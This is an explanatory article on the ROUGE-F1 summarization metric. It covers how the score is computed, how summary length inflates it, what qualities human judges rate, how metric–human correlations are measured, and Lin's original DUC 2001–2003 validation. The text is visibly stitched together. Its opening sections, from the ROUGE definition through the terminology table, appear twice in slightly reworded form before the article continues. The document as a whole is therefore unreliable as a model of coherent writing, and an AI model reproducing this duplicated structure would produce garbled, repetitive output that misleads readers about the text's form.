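# ROUGE-F1 and expert judgments of summaries: what the score measures and when it misleads

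## How ROUGE-F1 is calculated and what human judges rate

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of measures that score a machine-written summary by the words it shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-F1, the version most papers report, runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100 and call a rise from 0.40 to 0.41 a gain of one point. Researchers use it mainly to argue that one summarization system is better than another, since it is cheaper than having people read the summaries.

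A summarization system takes a long text, most often a news article, and returns a short one. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as a fluent text "that preserves the most salient information from the source document". Extractive systems copy sentences from the source, while abstractive systems write new sentences. The standard test material is CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with bullet-point highlights by the news sites' writers. The highlights are joined to form the reference summary. ROUGE scores the system's output, called the candidate summary, against this reference.

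The direct way to judge a candidate is to have people read it, but this is slow. Lin, who introduced the measure in *ROUGE* (2004), estimated that judging the summaries in one large evaluation on even a few simple questions about language and content would take more than 3,000 hours. The evaluation was part of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization contests under the US standards institute NIST. Careful judging is also expensive. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, cite a protocol for finding factual errors in computer-generated texts that took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about US$30 per 300-word text. At that rate, checking a hundred such texts from each of ten systems would cost $30,000. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers, note that researchers often avoid human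 evaluation or keep it small, especially when it requires experts. ROUGE needs only a stored set of references and a few minutes of computing.

ROUGE is therefore widely used. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed summarization papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and INLG) in 2023 and 2024 and found ROUGE in 79% of them. The next most common reference-based metric, at 44%, was BERTScore, which compares words by the numerical vectors a language model assigns to them. Reiter's 2022 blog post *Why is ROUGE so popular?* cites an earlier count by Gehrmann and colleagues, which found that every paper introducing a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used no other metric. The difference between the two figures is not evidence of a decline, because the 2021 count covered only papers with new models, while the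 later survey also included papers that ran no experiments, which lowers its percentage.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-N counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a candidate summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words (unigrams), and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words (bigrams). Let r be the number of n-grams in the reference, c the number in the candidate, and m the number of matches between them. Each occurrence can match only once, so if "the" appears three times in the candidate and twice in the reference, it adds two to m in ROUGE-1.

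Two fractions follow. Recall is the share of the reference that the candidate matches, R = m/r. Precision is the share of the candidate that finds a match, P = m/c. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), an average that stays close to the lower of the two. A candidate that simply reprinted the whole article might reach a recall of 1.00 with a precision of 0.05, and its F1 would be about 0.10. Putting the counts into the formula gives

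F1 = 2 · (m/c) · (m/r) / (m/c + m/r)

The numerator is 2m²/(rc) and the denominator is m(r + c)/(rc). The rc cancels, and so does one m:

F1 = 2m / (r + c)

So F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts. The score depends only on these counts and does not use the source article.

ROUGE-L replaces the count of shared n-grams with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the formulas, m is the length of that series, and r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the candidate. For summaries of several sentences, Lin compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and counts the reference words that belong to at least one of the resulting common subsequences. If a reference sentence consists of words 1 to 5, one candidate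 sentence contains words 1 and 2 in order, and another contains words 1, 3 and 5 in order, then four of the five words count as matched. If a document has several references, Lin scores the candidate against each and keeps the highest score, though some later software takes the mean.

Lin originally defined ROUGE-N as recall, and although the formula for ROUGE-L allowed a weighting between precision and recall, DUC set the weight so that only recall counted. This made sense while the contests fixed the length of every summary, because a system could not raise its recall by writing more. Lin also found good agreement with human scores on several of the DUC tasks in this setting. According to *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019), the practice of fixing the length ended around 2015. Neural systems began to produce summaries of whatever length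 they had learned from their training data, and in 2016 Nallapati and colleagues proposed F1 because it "can penalize longer summaries". Sun and colleagues report that the rest of the neural literature adopted F1 without further discussion. Gehrmann and colleagues trace the now customary trio of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L to a 2015 paper that picked some of the options used at DUC 2004, and they find no empirical reason for the choice.

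Lin's example of a reference summary, "police killed the gunman", has four unigrams and three bigrams ("police killed", "killed the", "the gunman"). The table shows scores for three candidate summaries compared with this reference. The scores count "kill" and "killed" as different words, although some software settings would treat them as the same word.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
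|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| the gunman killed police | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| officers shot the attacker dead | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The false sentence "The gunman killed police" scores higher on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L than "Officers shot the attacker dead", which is true and says nearly the same as the reference. All four words of the false sentence are in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 4/(4 + 4) = 1.00, the highest possible value. One of its three bigrams, "the gunman", matches, so its ROUGE-2 is 2 × 1/(3 + 3) = 0.33. The longest series of words in the same order as in the reference is two words, so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 2/(4 + 4) = 0.50. The true paraphrase shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are 2 × 1/(4 + 5) = 0.22, and its ROUGE-2 is zero.

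Lin used sentences like these to recommend ROUGE-L, and is right that it can distinguish "police kill the gunman" from a version with the roles reversed, which ROUGE-2 cannot do. However, sensitivity to word order does not improve the paraphrase's score, because the paraphrase uses different words.

Four-word sentences are an extreme case. Real references run to about fifty words and test sets to hundreds or thousands of articles, so errors in both directions might cancel in the average. Whether they do is an empirical question. Reiter's post begins with a case where they apparently did not. A master's student had good ROUGE scores for several popular summarization models, but every summary the student showed was deeply flawed, and many contained invented content that ruled out the intended use. This is one anecdote without numbers, but most users meet the metric in the same situation, with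 a good score and no ratings to compare it with.

### How length moves the score

If a reference and a summary have 50 words each and share 25, ROUGE-1 F1 is 2 × 25/(50 + 50) = 0.50. If the summary instead has 100 words and shares 30 with the reference, it covers more of the reference, so recall rises from 0.50 to 0.60. But precision falls from 0.50 to 0.30, and F1 falls to 2 × 30/(50 + 100) = 0.40.

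This looks like the penalty on long summaries that Nallapati and colleagues had in mind, but it applies only when too few of the added words match. Adding k words of which j match raises F1 whenever j/k is greater than m/(r + c), which is half the current F1. At a score of 0.50, more than a quarter of the added words have to match. At 0.30, more than 15% is enough, and in English a fair part of that can come from words like "the" and "of", so a weak summary can raise its score by getting longer, up to a point.

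Sun and colleagues measured how summary length affects ROUGE F1 on the CNN/DailyMail test set. They used four methods to produce summaries of different lengths, including one that picked sentences from the article at random. For all four, F1 rose steeply with length at first and then declined slowly, and beyond 100 words no method did better than its own shorter summaries. But the systems people were comparing wrote between 43 and 85 words on average, a range in which F1 was still rising. Over that range, the random method's ROUGE-1 F1 rose from 0.245 to 0.296, a gain of five points from length alone.

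A difference of five points is enough to change a ranking. Sun and colleagues re-evaluated 16 published systems and variants by dividing each system's score by that of a random system with summaries of equal length. Before the division, Lead-3, a baseline that returns the first three sentences of the article, scored 0.401 with 85 words. The pointer-generator with coverage, an abstractive neural system from 2017, scored 0.392 with 62 words. After the division, the neural system was ahead, 1.40 to 1.35. This is only one possible correction, and it tends to favor short summaries because a short random text is easier to beat by a wide margin. However, the uncorrected comparison is no more neutral.

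The same thing happens with much shorter texts, such as headlines. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) compared the usual baseline, the first eight words of the input, with roughly the first 18 and found a difference of 4.2 points in ROUGE-1 F1. Summaries of very different lengths can also get nearly the same score. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), one system's CNN/DailyMail summaries had nearly the same ROUGE-1 F1 as another's but were about 40% longer, which would matter to a reader who wanted a brief summary.

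### What judges rate

People who rate summaries usually score several qualities separately. Fluency is how grammatical and readable the individual sentences are. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together as one text. Informativeness is how well the summary covers the important content of the source, and faithfulness is whether the source supports everything the summary says. Unsupported content is called hallucination. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a distinction between intrinsic hallucination, which misstates something in the source (a "former London mayoral candidate" becomes a "former London mayor"), and extrinsic hallucination, which adds something the source does not mention. An extrinsic addition may be true. Some studies also ask for a conciseness rating or one overall rating.

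A summary can rate high on one of these qualities and low on another. Fabbri and colleagues print three machine summaries of a news story about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover, with experts' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. One summary got 5.0 on everything. In another, the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and the experts gave it 4.7 for fluency but 2.0 for faithfulness. In the third, it was "caught on camera camera camera", and they gave it 1.7 for fluency but 5.0 for faithfulness. Any single score has to place one of the two flawed summaries above the other, and the right order depends on whether the reader minds bad English or false statements more.

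Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small paid tasks, gave the same three summaries similar scores. Their average fluency ratings were 3.4, 3.4 and 2.8. For faithfulness, they rated the "manhole cover" summary slightly above the "camera" one, 3.4 to 3.2, whereas the experts had rated the "camera" summary three points higher. Whether a study finds that a metric agrees with "human judgment" can therefore depend a good deal on who the judges were.

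Names are a further source of confusion, because studies use different words for the same quality and the same word for different ones.

| Quality | Fabbri and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | fluency | – | – |
| Coherence | coherence | – | coherence |
| Informativeness | relevance | informativeness | informativeness |
| Faithfulness | consistency | relevance | faithfulness |
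| Conciseness | – | verbosity, unnecessary content | conciseness |

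## How ROUGE-F1 is calculated and what human judges rate

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of measures that score a machine-written summary by the words it shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-F1, the version most papers report, runs from 0 to 1, but many papers multiply it by 100, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.41 is a gain of one "point". Researchers mainly use it as a cheap substitute for human readers when arguing that one summarization system is better than another.

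A summarization system turns a long text, most often a news article, into a short one. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as a fluent text "that preserves the most salient information from the source document". Extractive systems copy sentences from the source, while abstractive systems write new ones. The standard test material is CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with human-written bullet-point highlights. The highlights are joined together to form the reference summary. ROUGE scores the system's output, called the candidate summary, against this reference.

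The direct way to find out whether a candidate is any good is to have people read it, but this is slow and expensive. In *ROUGE*, the 2004 paper that introduced the measure, Lin estimated that judging even a few simple questions about language and content would take more than 3,000 hours for one large evaluation. That evaluation was part of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarization contests run by the US standards institute NIST. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023) cite a protocol for finding factual errors in computer-generated texts. Annotating a 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about US$30, so evaluating ten systems on a hundred such texts each would cost $30,000. In *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often avoid human evaluation or keep it small,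 especially when it requires experts. ROUGE needs only a stored set of references and a little computing time.

*References Matter* (2025) surveyed summarization papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and INLG) in 2023 and 2024 and found ROUGE in 79% of them. The next most common reference-based metric, at 44%, was BERTScore, which compares words by the numerical vectors a language model assigns to them. In a 2022 blog post, *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, Reiter cites a count by Gehrmann and colleagues, who found that every paper introducing a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used no other metric. The difference between the two surveys is not evidence of a decline, because the 2021 count covered only papers with new models, while the later survey also included papers that ran no experiments, which lowers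 its percentage.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-N counts the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a candidate summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words (unigrams), and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words (bigrams). Let r be the number of n-grams in the reference, c the number in the candidate, and m the number of matches between them. Each occurrence can match only once, so if "the" appears three times in the candidate and twice in the reference, it adds two to m.

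Two fractions follow. Recall is the share of the reference that the candidate matches, R = m/r. Precision is the share of the candidate that finds a match, P = m/c. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), an average that stays close to the lower of the two. A candidate that simply reprinted the whole article might reach a recall of 1.00 with a precision of 0.05, and its F1 would be about 0.10. Putting the counts into the formula gives

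F1 = 2 · (m/c) · (m/r) / (m/c + m/r)

The numerator is 2m²/(rc) and the denominator is m(r + c)/(rc). The rc cancels, and so does one m:

F1 = 2m / (r + c)

F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two texts. It depends only on these counts and does not use the source article.

ROUGE-L replaces the n-gram count with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here m is that length, and r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the candidate. For summaries of several sentences, Lin finds the longest common subsequence of each reference sentence with every candidate sentence, and counts the reference words that appear in at least one of them. If a reference sentence consists of words 1 to 5, one candidate sentence contains words 1 and 2 in order,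 and another contains words 1, 3 and 5 in order, then four of the five words count as matched. If a document has several references, Lin scores the candidate against each and keeps the highest score, though some later software can take the mean instead.

Lin originally defined ROUGE-N as recall. The formula for ROUGE-L allowed a weighting between precision and recall, but DUC set the weight so that only recall counted. This made sense while the contests fixed the length of every summary, because a system could not raise its recall by writing more. Lin found good agreement with human scores on several DUC tasks in this setting. According to Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, the practice of fixing the length ended around 2015. Neural systems began to produce summaries of varying length, and in 2016 Nallapati and colleagues proposed F1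 because it "can penalize longer summaries". Sun and colleagues report that other researchers working on neural summarization then adopted F1 without further discussion. Gehrmann and colleagues trace the now customary trio of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L to a 2015 paper that picked some of the options used at DUC 2004, and they find no empirical reason for the choice.

Lin's example reference, "police killed the gunman", has four unigrams and three bigrams ("police killed", "killed the", "the gunman"). The table gives scores for three candidates compared with this reference. It treats "kill" and "killed" as different words, though some software settings would count them as a match.

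| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| the gunman killed police | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| officers shot the attacker dead | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The false sentence "The gunman killed police" scores higher on all three measures than "Officers shot the attacker dead", which is true and means nearly the same as the reference. All four words of the false sentence are in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 4/(4 + 4) = 1.00, the highest possible value. One of its three bigrams, "the gunman", matches, so its ROUGE-2 is 2 × 1/(3 + 3) = 0.33. Its longest sequence of words in the same order as the reference has two words, so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 2/(4 + 4) = 0.50. The true sentence shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are 2 × 1/(4 + 5) = 0.22, and its ROUGE-2 is zero.

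Lin used sentences like these to recommend ROUGE-L, which can distinguish "police kill the gunman" from a version with the roles reversed, while ROUGE-2 cannot. But sensitivity to word order doesn't help with the paraphrase, which uses different words.

Four-word sentences are an extreme case. References in CNN/DailyMail run to about 55 words, and errors in both directions might cancel when researchers average over many articles. They apparently did not in the case Reiter begins with. A master's student had good ROUGE scores for several popular summarization models, but every summary the student showed was deeply flawed, with so much invented content that the models couldn't be used as intended. This is one anecdote without numbers, but many users are in the same position, with a good score and no ratings to compare it with.

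### How length moves the score

If a 50-word reference and a 50-word candidate share 25 words, ROUGE-1 F1 is 2 × 25/(50 + 50) = 0.50. If the system instead writes 100 words and matches 30, the summary covers more of the reference, so recall rises from 0.50 to 0.60. But precision falls from 0.50 to 0.30, and F1 falls to 2 × 30/(50 + 100) = 0.40.

This looks like the penalty on long summaries that Nallapati and colleagues had in mind, but it lowers the score only when too few of the added words match. Adding k words of which j match raises F1 whenever j/k is greater than m/(r + c), which is half the current F1. At a score of 0.50, more than 25% of the added words have to match. At 0.30, anything above 15% is enough, and in English a fair part of that can come from words like "the" and "of", so a weak summary can raise its score by running somewhat longer.

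Sun and colleagues measured how summary length affects ROUGE-F1 on the CNN/DailyMail test set. They had four methods produce summaries of different lengths, including one that picked sentences from the article at random. For all four, F1 rose steeply with length and then declined slowly, and beyond 100 words no method did better than its own shorter summaries. But the systems people were comparing wrote between 43 and 85 words on average, where F1 was still rising with length. Over that range, the random method's ROUGE-1 F1 rose from 0.245 to 0.296, a gain of about five points from length alone.

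A difference of five points is enough to change a ranking. Sun and colleagues re-ranked 16 systems after dividing each system's score by that of a random system of equal length. Lead-3, the baseline that returns the first three sentences of the article, had originally scored 0.401 with 85 words. The pointer-generator with coverage, an abstractive neural system from 2017, had scored 0.392 with 62 words, so it appeared to be worse than a method that does no real summarizing. After the division, the neural system was ahead, 1.40 to 1.35. This is only one possible correction, and it tends to favor short summaries because it is easier to beat a short random text by a wide margin, but the uncorrected comparison is no more neutral.

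The same thing happens with much shorter texts. For headline generation, *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) compared the usual baseline, the first eight words of the input, with the first 18 or so, and found a difference of 4.2 points in ROUGE-1 F1. Conversely, in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), two systems had nearly the same ROUGE-1 F1 on CNN/DailyMail, although one system's summaries were about 40% longer. That difference would matter to a reader who wanted a brief summary.

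### What judges rate

People who rate summaries usually score several qualities separately. Fluency is how grammatical and readable the individual sentences are, and coherence is how well they fit together as one text. Informativeness is how well the summary covers what matters in the source, and faithfulness is whether the source supports everything the summary says. Unsupported content is called hallucination. Gehrmann and colleagues repeat an earlier distinction between intrinsic hallucination, which misstates something in the source (a "former London mayoral candidate" becomes a "former London mayor"), and extrinsic hallucination, which adds something, possibly true, that the source does not mention. Some studies also ask raters to judge conciseness or give one overall rating.

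A summary can do well on one of these qualities and badly on another. Fabbri and colleagues print three machine summaries of a news story about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover, with average expert ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. One summary got 5.0 on everything. In another, the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and the experts gave it 4.7 for fluency but 2.0 for faithfulness. In the third, it was "caught on camera camera camera", and they gave it 1.7 for fluency but 5.0 for faithfulness. Any single score ranks one of the two flawed summaries above the other or ranks them equally, and the right ranking depends on whether the reader minds bad English or false statements more.

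Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small paid tasks, gave the same three summaries similar scores. Their average fluency ratings were 3.4, 3.4 and 2.8. For faithfulness, they rated the "manhole cover" summary slightly above the "camera" one, 3.4 to 3.2, whereas the experts had rated the "camera" summary three points higher. When a study finds that a metric agrees or disagrees with "human judgment", it matters a good deal whether the judges were experts or crowd workers.

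Terminology also causes confusion. The table lists the terms used in two studies already mentioned alongside those in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), which compares language-model summaries with human references.

| Quality | Fabbri and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | fluency | – | – |
| Coherence | coherence | – | coherence |
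| Informativeness | relevance | informativeness | informativeness |
| Faithfulness | consistency | relevance | faithfulness |
| Conciseness | – | verbosity, unnecessary content | conciseness |

Studies use "relevance" to mean different things. Fabbri and colleagues use it to mean informativeness. Sun and colleagues, who took the term from an earlier study, asked whether the details in the summary are consistent with those in the article, which is faithfulness. "Coverage", a usual term at DUC, is close to informativeness, but the DUC judges checked how much of a human-written summary the candidate contained, without going back to the article. This makes their task somewhat similar to ROUGE, which also compares the candidate with a human-written summary.

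Inconsistent definitions are common in research on text generation. Gehrmann and colleagues report that Howcroft and others reviewed 165 papers and found 204 names for qualities, which they reduced to 71 criteria. "Fluency" alone had 15 meanings, and more than half of the 478 rating questions came without a definition. Definitions also vary between papers that use the same data. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) looked at three papers that had language models rate the fluency of the SummEval summaries. One used the original definition but confused it with "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder, another gave no definition, and the third made up its own.

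Most raters use a Likert scale, such as 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Becker and colleagues counted 22 papers that used Likert scales, ten that used pairwise comparison, where the rater picks the better of two texts, and two where the rater picks the best and worst of several. Likert ratings show how far apart two summaries are as well as which is better. However, they don't show which sentence the rater disliked, and one person's 4 may be another's 3. Some studies combine methods. In *References Matter*, three master's students in computational linguistics rated human-written summaries and those of four language models from 1 to 5 on the four qualities of Fabbri and colleagues. They also picked a best and a worst summary for each document.

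Human ratings also depend on length. Sun and colleagues showed crowd workers the opening sentences of news articles, up to a limit of 50, 70, 90 or 110 words, and the average informativeness rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale. This is reasonable, since a longer extract contains more information. But a metric's scores can then correlate with judges' informativeness ratings partly because both vary with length.

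Before comparing a metric with raters, it also helps to know how much the raters agree with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. The correction for chance matters when nearly everything gets the same rating. In *References Matter*, the four language models had average fluency ratings between 4.68 and 4.82 out of 5. Two raters who gave mostly fives at random would agree most of the time, but their alpha would still be near zero. Low agreement also limits any metric, because no score can match all the raters when they rank the same summaries differently. Yet Becker and colleagues found only 13 uses of an agreement measure in the papers they reviewed, compared with 43 uses of a rating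 method.

### Comparing scores with ratings

Meta-evaluation means testing a metric. According to *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024), early studies tested whether a metric could distinguish human-written summaries from machine-written ones, and the widely accepted test today is whether its scores agree with human judgments. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Kendall's tau uses only the order of the items. It is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 0.40, with no ties, means that the two rankings agree on 70% of the pairs.

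People can use a metric to compare systems or to compare summaries of the same text. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) defines a correlation between metric scores and human ratings for each use. To calculate the system-level correlation, one averages each system's scores and ratings over all documents and then correlates the averages. For the summary-level correlation, one correlates the scores and ratings within each document and then averages the correlations.

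ROUGE-F1 scores and human ratings can differ widely on the same data. In this invented example, three systems summarize three documents, and each cell shows the ROUGE-1 F1 score followed by a human rating from 1 to 5.

| Document | System A | System B | System C | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 / 5 | 0.40 / 3 | 0.20 / 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.32 / 4 | 0.36 / 3 | 0.34 / 2 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.34 / 4 | 0.32 / 3 | 0.36 / 2 | −0.33 |
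| Average | 0.42 / 4.3 | 0.36 / 3.0 | 0.30 / 1.7 | |

The averages in the bottom row fall in the same order for ROUGE and for the judges, so the system-level tau is 1.00. In each of documents 2 and 3, ROUGE gets two of the three pairs wrong, so the summary-level tau is only (1.00 − 0.33 − 0.33)/3 = 0.11. The system-level tau is higher here because one document with large differences outweighs two with small ones. With real data, it is usually higher because chance errors in single scores cancel out across a hundred documents, so even a slight tendency for ROUGE to agree with the judges shows up in the averages.

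Papers also use different terms for these correlations. *References Matter* uses "instance-level" where others use "summary-level". *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls the correlation averaged over documents "sample-level" and uses "summary-level" for a single correlation over all summaries pooled together. For the nine cells above, Pearson's correlation is 1.00 at the system level, 0.00 when averaged over documents, and 0.74 when all summaries are pooled. A reader who sees a "summary-level correlation" of 0.74 therefore has to check how the researchers computed it.

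Based on practice in other sciences, Reiter asks for a correlation of at least 0.7, and ideally 0.85, with high-quality human evaluation. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and it is stricter for Kendall's tau than for Pearson's coefficient because tau is usually lower on the same data. The correlation also means little when there are few systems. Four systems form only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau from 1.00 to 0.67. *References Matter* omitted the system-level correlation for its four language models for this reason.

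A high system-level correlation can also come from comparing good systems with plainly bad ones. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) recalculated the correlations for pairs of systems of similar quality. The results for BERTScore and QAEval, a metric based on question answering, were much worse than under the standard definition. Gehrmann and colleagues summarize the finding as a near-zero correlation for ROUGE and other recent metrics. Close pairs are common in published comparisons. For example, the three highest ROUGE-1 F1 scores among the 16 systems that Sun and colleagues re-examined were 0.409, 0.410 and 0.412.

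## The first validation on DUC news summaries, 2001 to 2003

The strongest evidence for ROUGE comes from the paper that introduced it. Lin compared the scores with human judgments that NIST had collected for the DUC contests of 2001, 2002 and 2003. The data included more than 14,000 summaries of single articles, with 149 to 624 per system. Later collections are much smaller. The two used in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* have ratings for 100 summaries per system.

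Research groups entered their own systems in DUC, and the number of groups grew from 15 to more than three dozen over the first six years, according to *DUC in context*. The systems had to summarize single newspaper and newswire articles in about 100 words in 2001 and 2002, and in about 10 words, like a headline, in 2003. They also had to summarize sets of these articles on one topic, such as Hurricane Andrew, at lengths from 10 to 400 words.

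### How the judges scored coverage

Lin, in *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, a companion paper from the same year, describes the judging. The judges were NIST assessors, who also wrote the reference summaries. An assessor saw a candidate next to one reference, which came divided into units of a sentence or a clause. For each unit, the assessor marked the parts of the candidate that shared content with it and estimated how much of the unit they expressed. In 2001 the possible answers were "all", "most", "some", "hardly any" and "none", which Lin converted to numbers from 1 to 0. In later years they were percentages in steps of 20. The coverage score is

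C = (number of marked units × E) / (number of units in the reference)

where E is the estimate of completeness, from 0 to 1. This is a form of recall, like ROUGE at DUC, except that a person decides what counts as a match. If a reference has eight units and the candidate expresses about 60% of the content of four of them, its coverage is 4 × 0.6/8 = 0.30. Real scores were often about this low. One system from 2001 had an average coverage of 0.34 on single articles, and another had 0.18 on sets of articles.

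The assessors were fairly consistent. Different systems sometimes produced the same text, so an assessor could rate the same pair of texts more than once. In 2001 the assessors agreed with their own earlier ratings about 82% of the time for summaries of single articles and 92% for summaries of sets of articles.

### The correlations

Lin tested 17 variants: ROUGE-1 to ROUGE-9, ROUGE-L, and seven others that give extra weight to consecutive matches or count pairs of words with gaps between them. For each task, Lin calculated the system-level correlation between ROUGE and coverage. The table shows Pearson's coefficient for the three commonly used variants, with one reference and the words unchanged. The system counts include one or two simple baselines.

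| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Single article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Single article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Set of articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Set of articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
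| Set of articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The results for single articles are very good, which helps explain why researchers adopted ROUGE. All nine correlations are above the 0.7 that Reiter asks for, and in 2002 the ROUGE scores alone were enough to predict the systems' coverage almost exactly.

The 2002 results are so good that they need an explanation. Even ROUGE-9, which counts only shared runs of nine words, had a correlation of 0.97, up from 0.65 in 2001. Lin suggests that the larger number of judged summaries may be the reason, but this is probably only part of it. In the companion paper, Lin recalculated the 2001 correlation for ROUGE-1 on random samples of different sizes, leaving out common words such as "the" and "of". Going from 71 to 136 articles raised the average correlation from 0.75 to 0.83, so another doubling would be unlikely to bring it to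 0.99, the value for 2002 with common words left out. A few of the 2002 systems may also have been much better or worse than the rest, and with only 14 systems, one or two outliers can dominate Pearson's coefficient. Lin's tables don't include the systems' scores, so a reader can't check this.

The same resampling shows that ROUGE gives little information about a single summary. With one summary per system, the average correlation between ROUGE-1 and coverage was 0.02 with one reference and 0.04 with three. With 31 articles it was 0.60. Lin calculated that a contest needed 86 articles with one reference each, or 71 with three, before the correlation was reliably significant. Significance means only that the true correlation is unlikely to be zero, a much weaker requirement than Reiter's.

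ROUGE correlated less well with human judgments on summaries of sets of articles. With 14 systems, a Pearson correlation has to exceed 0.532 to be significant at the 95% level, and in 2001 neither ROUGE-1 nor ROUGE-L did. When Lin left out common words, the correlation for ROUGE-1 rose from 0.48 to 0.86 in 2001, from 0.66 to 0.77 in 2002, and from 0.58 to 0.71 in 2003, apparently because matches on words like "the" and "of" had added a lot of noise. But the same setting lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.96 to 0.90 on the 10-word summaries, and ROUGE-2 from 0.83 to 0.80 on the sets of articles in 2002, so no single setting was best in every case. Lin thought the small number of judged summaries, about 30 per system in two of the three years, might explain the weaker results, and called high correlation on sets of articles an open problem.

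### What coverage left out

The assessors also judged the writing. In 2001 they rated grammaticality, cohesion and organization, according to *Evaluation basics*, a NIST slide from that contest. For the next contest, NIST (2002) lists 12 questions about the quality of each summary. Lin used none of these ratings, so the correlations in the table don't account for fluency or coherence. A summary's coverage would stay the same even if its sentences were in reverse order.

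The coverage score did not measure faithfulness either. Adding a false sentence to a summary does not lower the score, because the summary still covers the same units. This matters little for a system that copies whole sentences from the article, but much more for one that writes its own.

A later study, *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE* (Graham, 2015), included ratings of the writing as well as coverage. It used data from DUC 2004, where assessors had graded each summary from A to E on seven questions of linguistic quality. Graham converted these grades to percentages and averaged them, then averaged the result with the coverage score to get an overall human assessment.

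The two human scores, coverage and linguistic quality, measure different things, and Graham cites an earlier study that found no significant correlation between them. ROUGE correlated much better with coverage. The F1 version of ROUGE-2, with common words kept, had a system-level correlation of 0.91 with coverage, 0.59 with linguistic quality and 0.75 with the two combined. The coverage figure confirms Lin's result on another year's data. The linguistic quality figure is the kind of result that was missing in 2004. It is well above zero, perhaps because systems that chose better content also tended to write better, but it is too low for ROUGE to be used to decide which of two systems writes better English.

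### From recall to F1

The choice between recall and F1 hardly mattered while the contests fixed summary length. For a given reference and a fixed candidate length, F1 is recall multiplied by a constant. If the reference and the candidate both have 100 words, recall and F1 are equal. Lin's results therefore apply to F1 too, as long as all the systems write summaries of the same length.

Neural systems did not meet this condition. *SummaRuNNer* (2016), which presents an extractive neural system, follows Nallapati and colleagues in reporting F1 on full-length CNN/DailyMail summaries. The system always returned the three sentences it rated most probable. The paper notes that this gave high recall but reduced precision, and suggests that adjusting the length might raise F1 further. A system could then score higher by choosing a better summary length, which was not possible in the setting where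 Lin had tested the measure.

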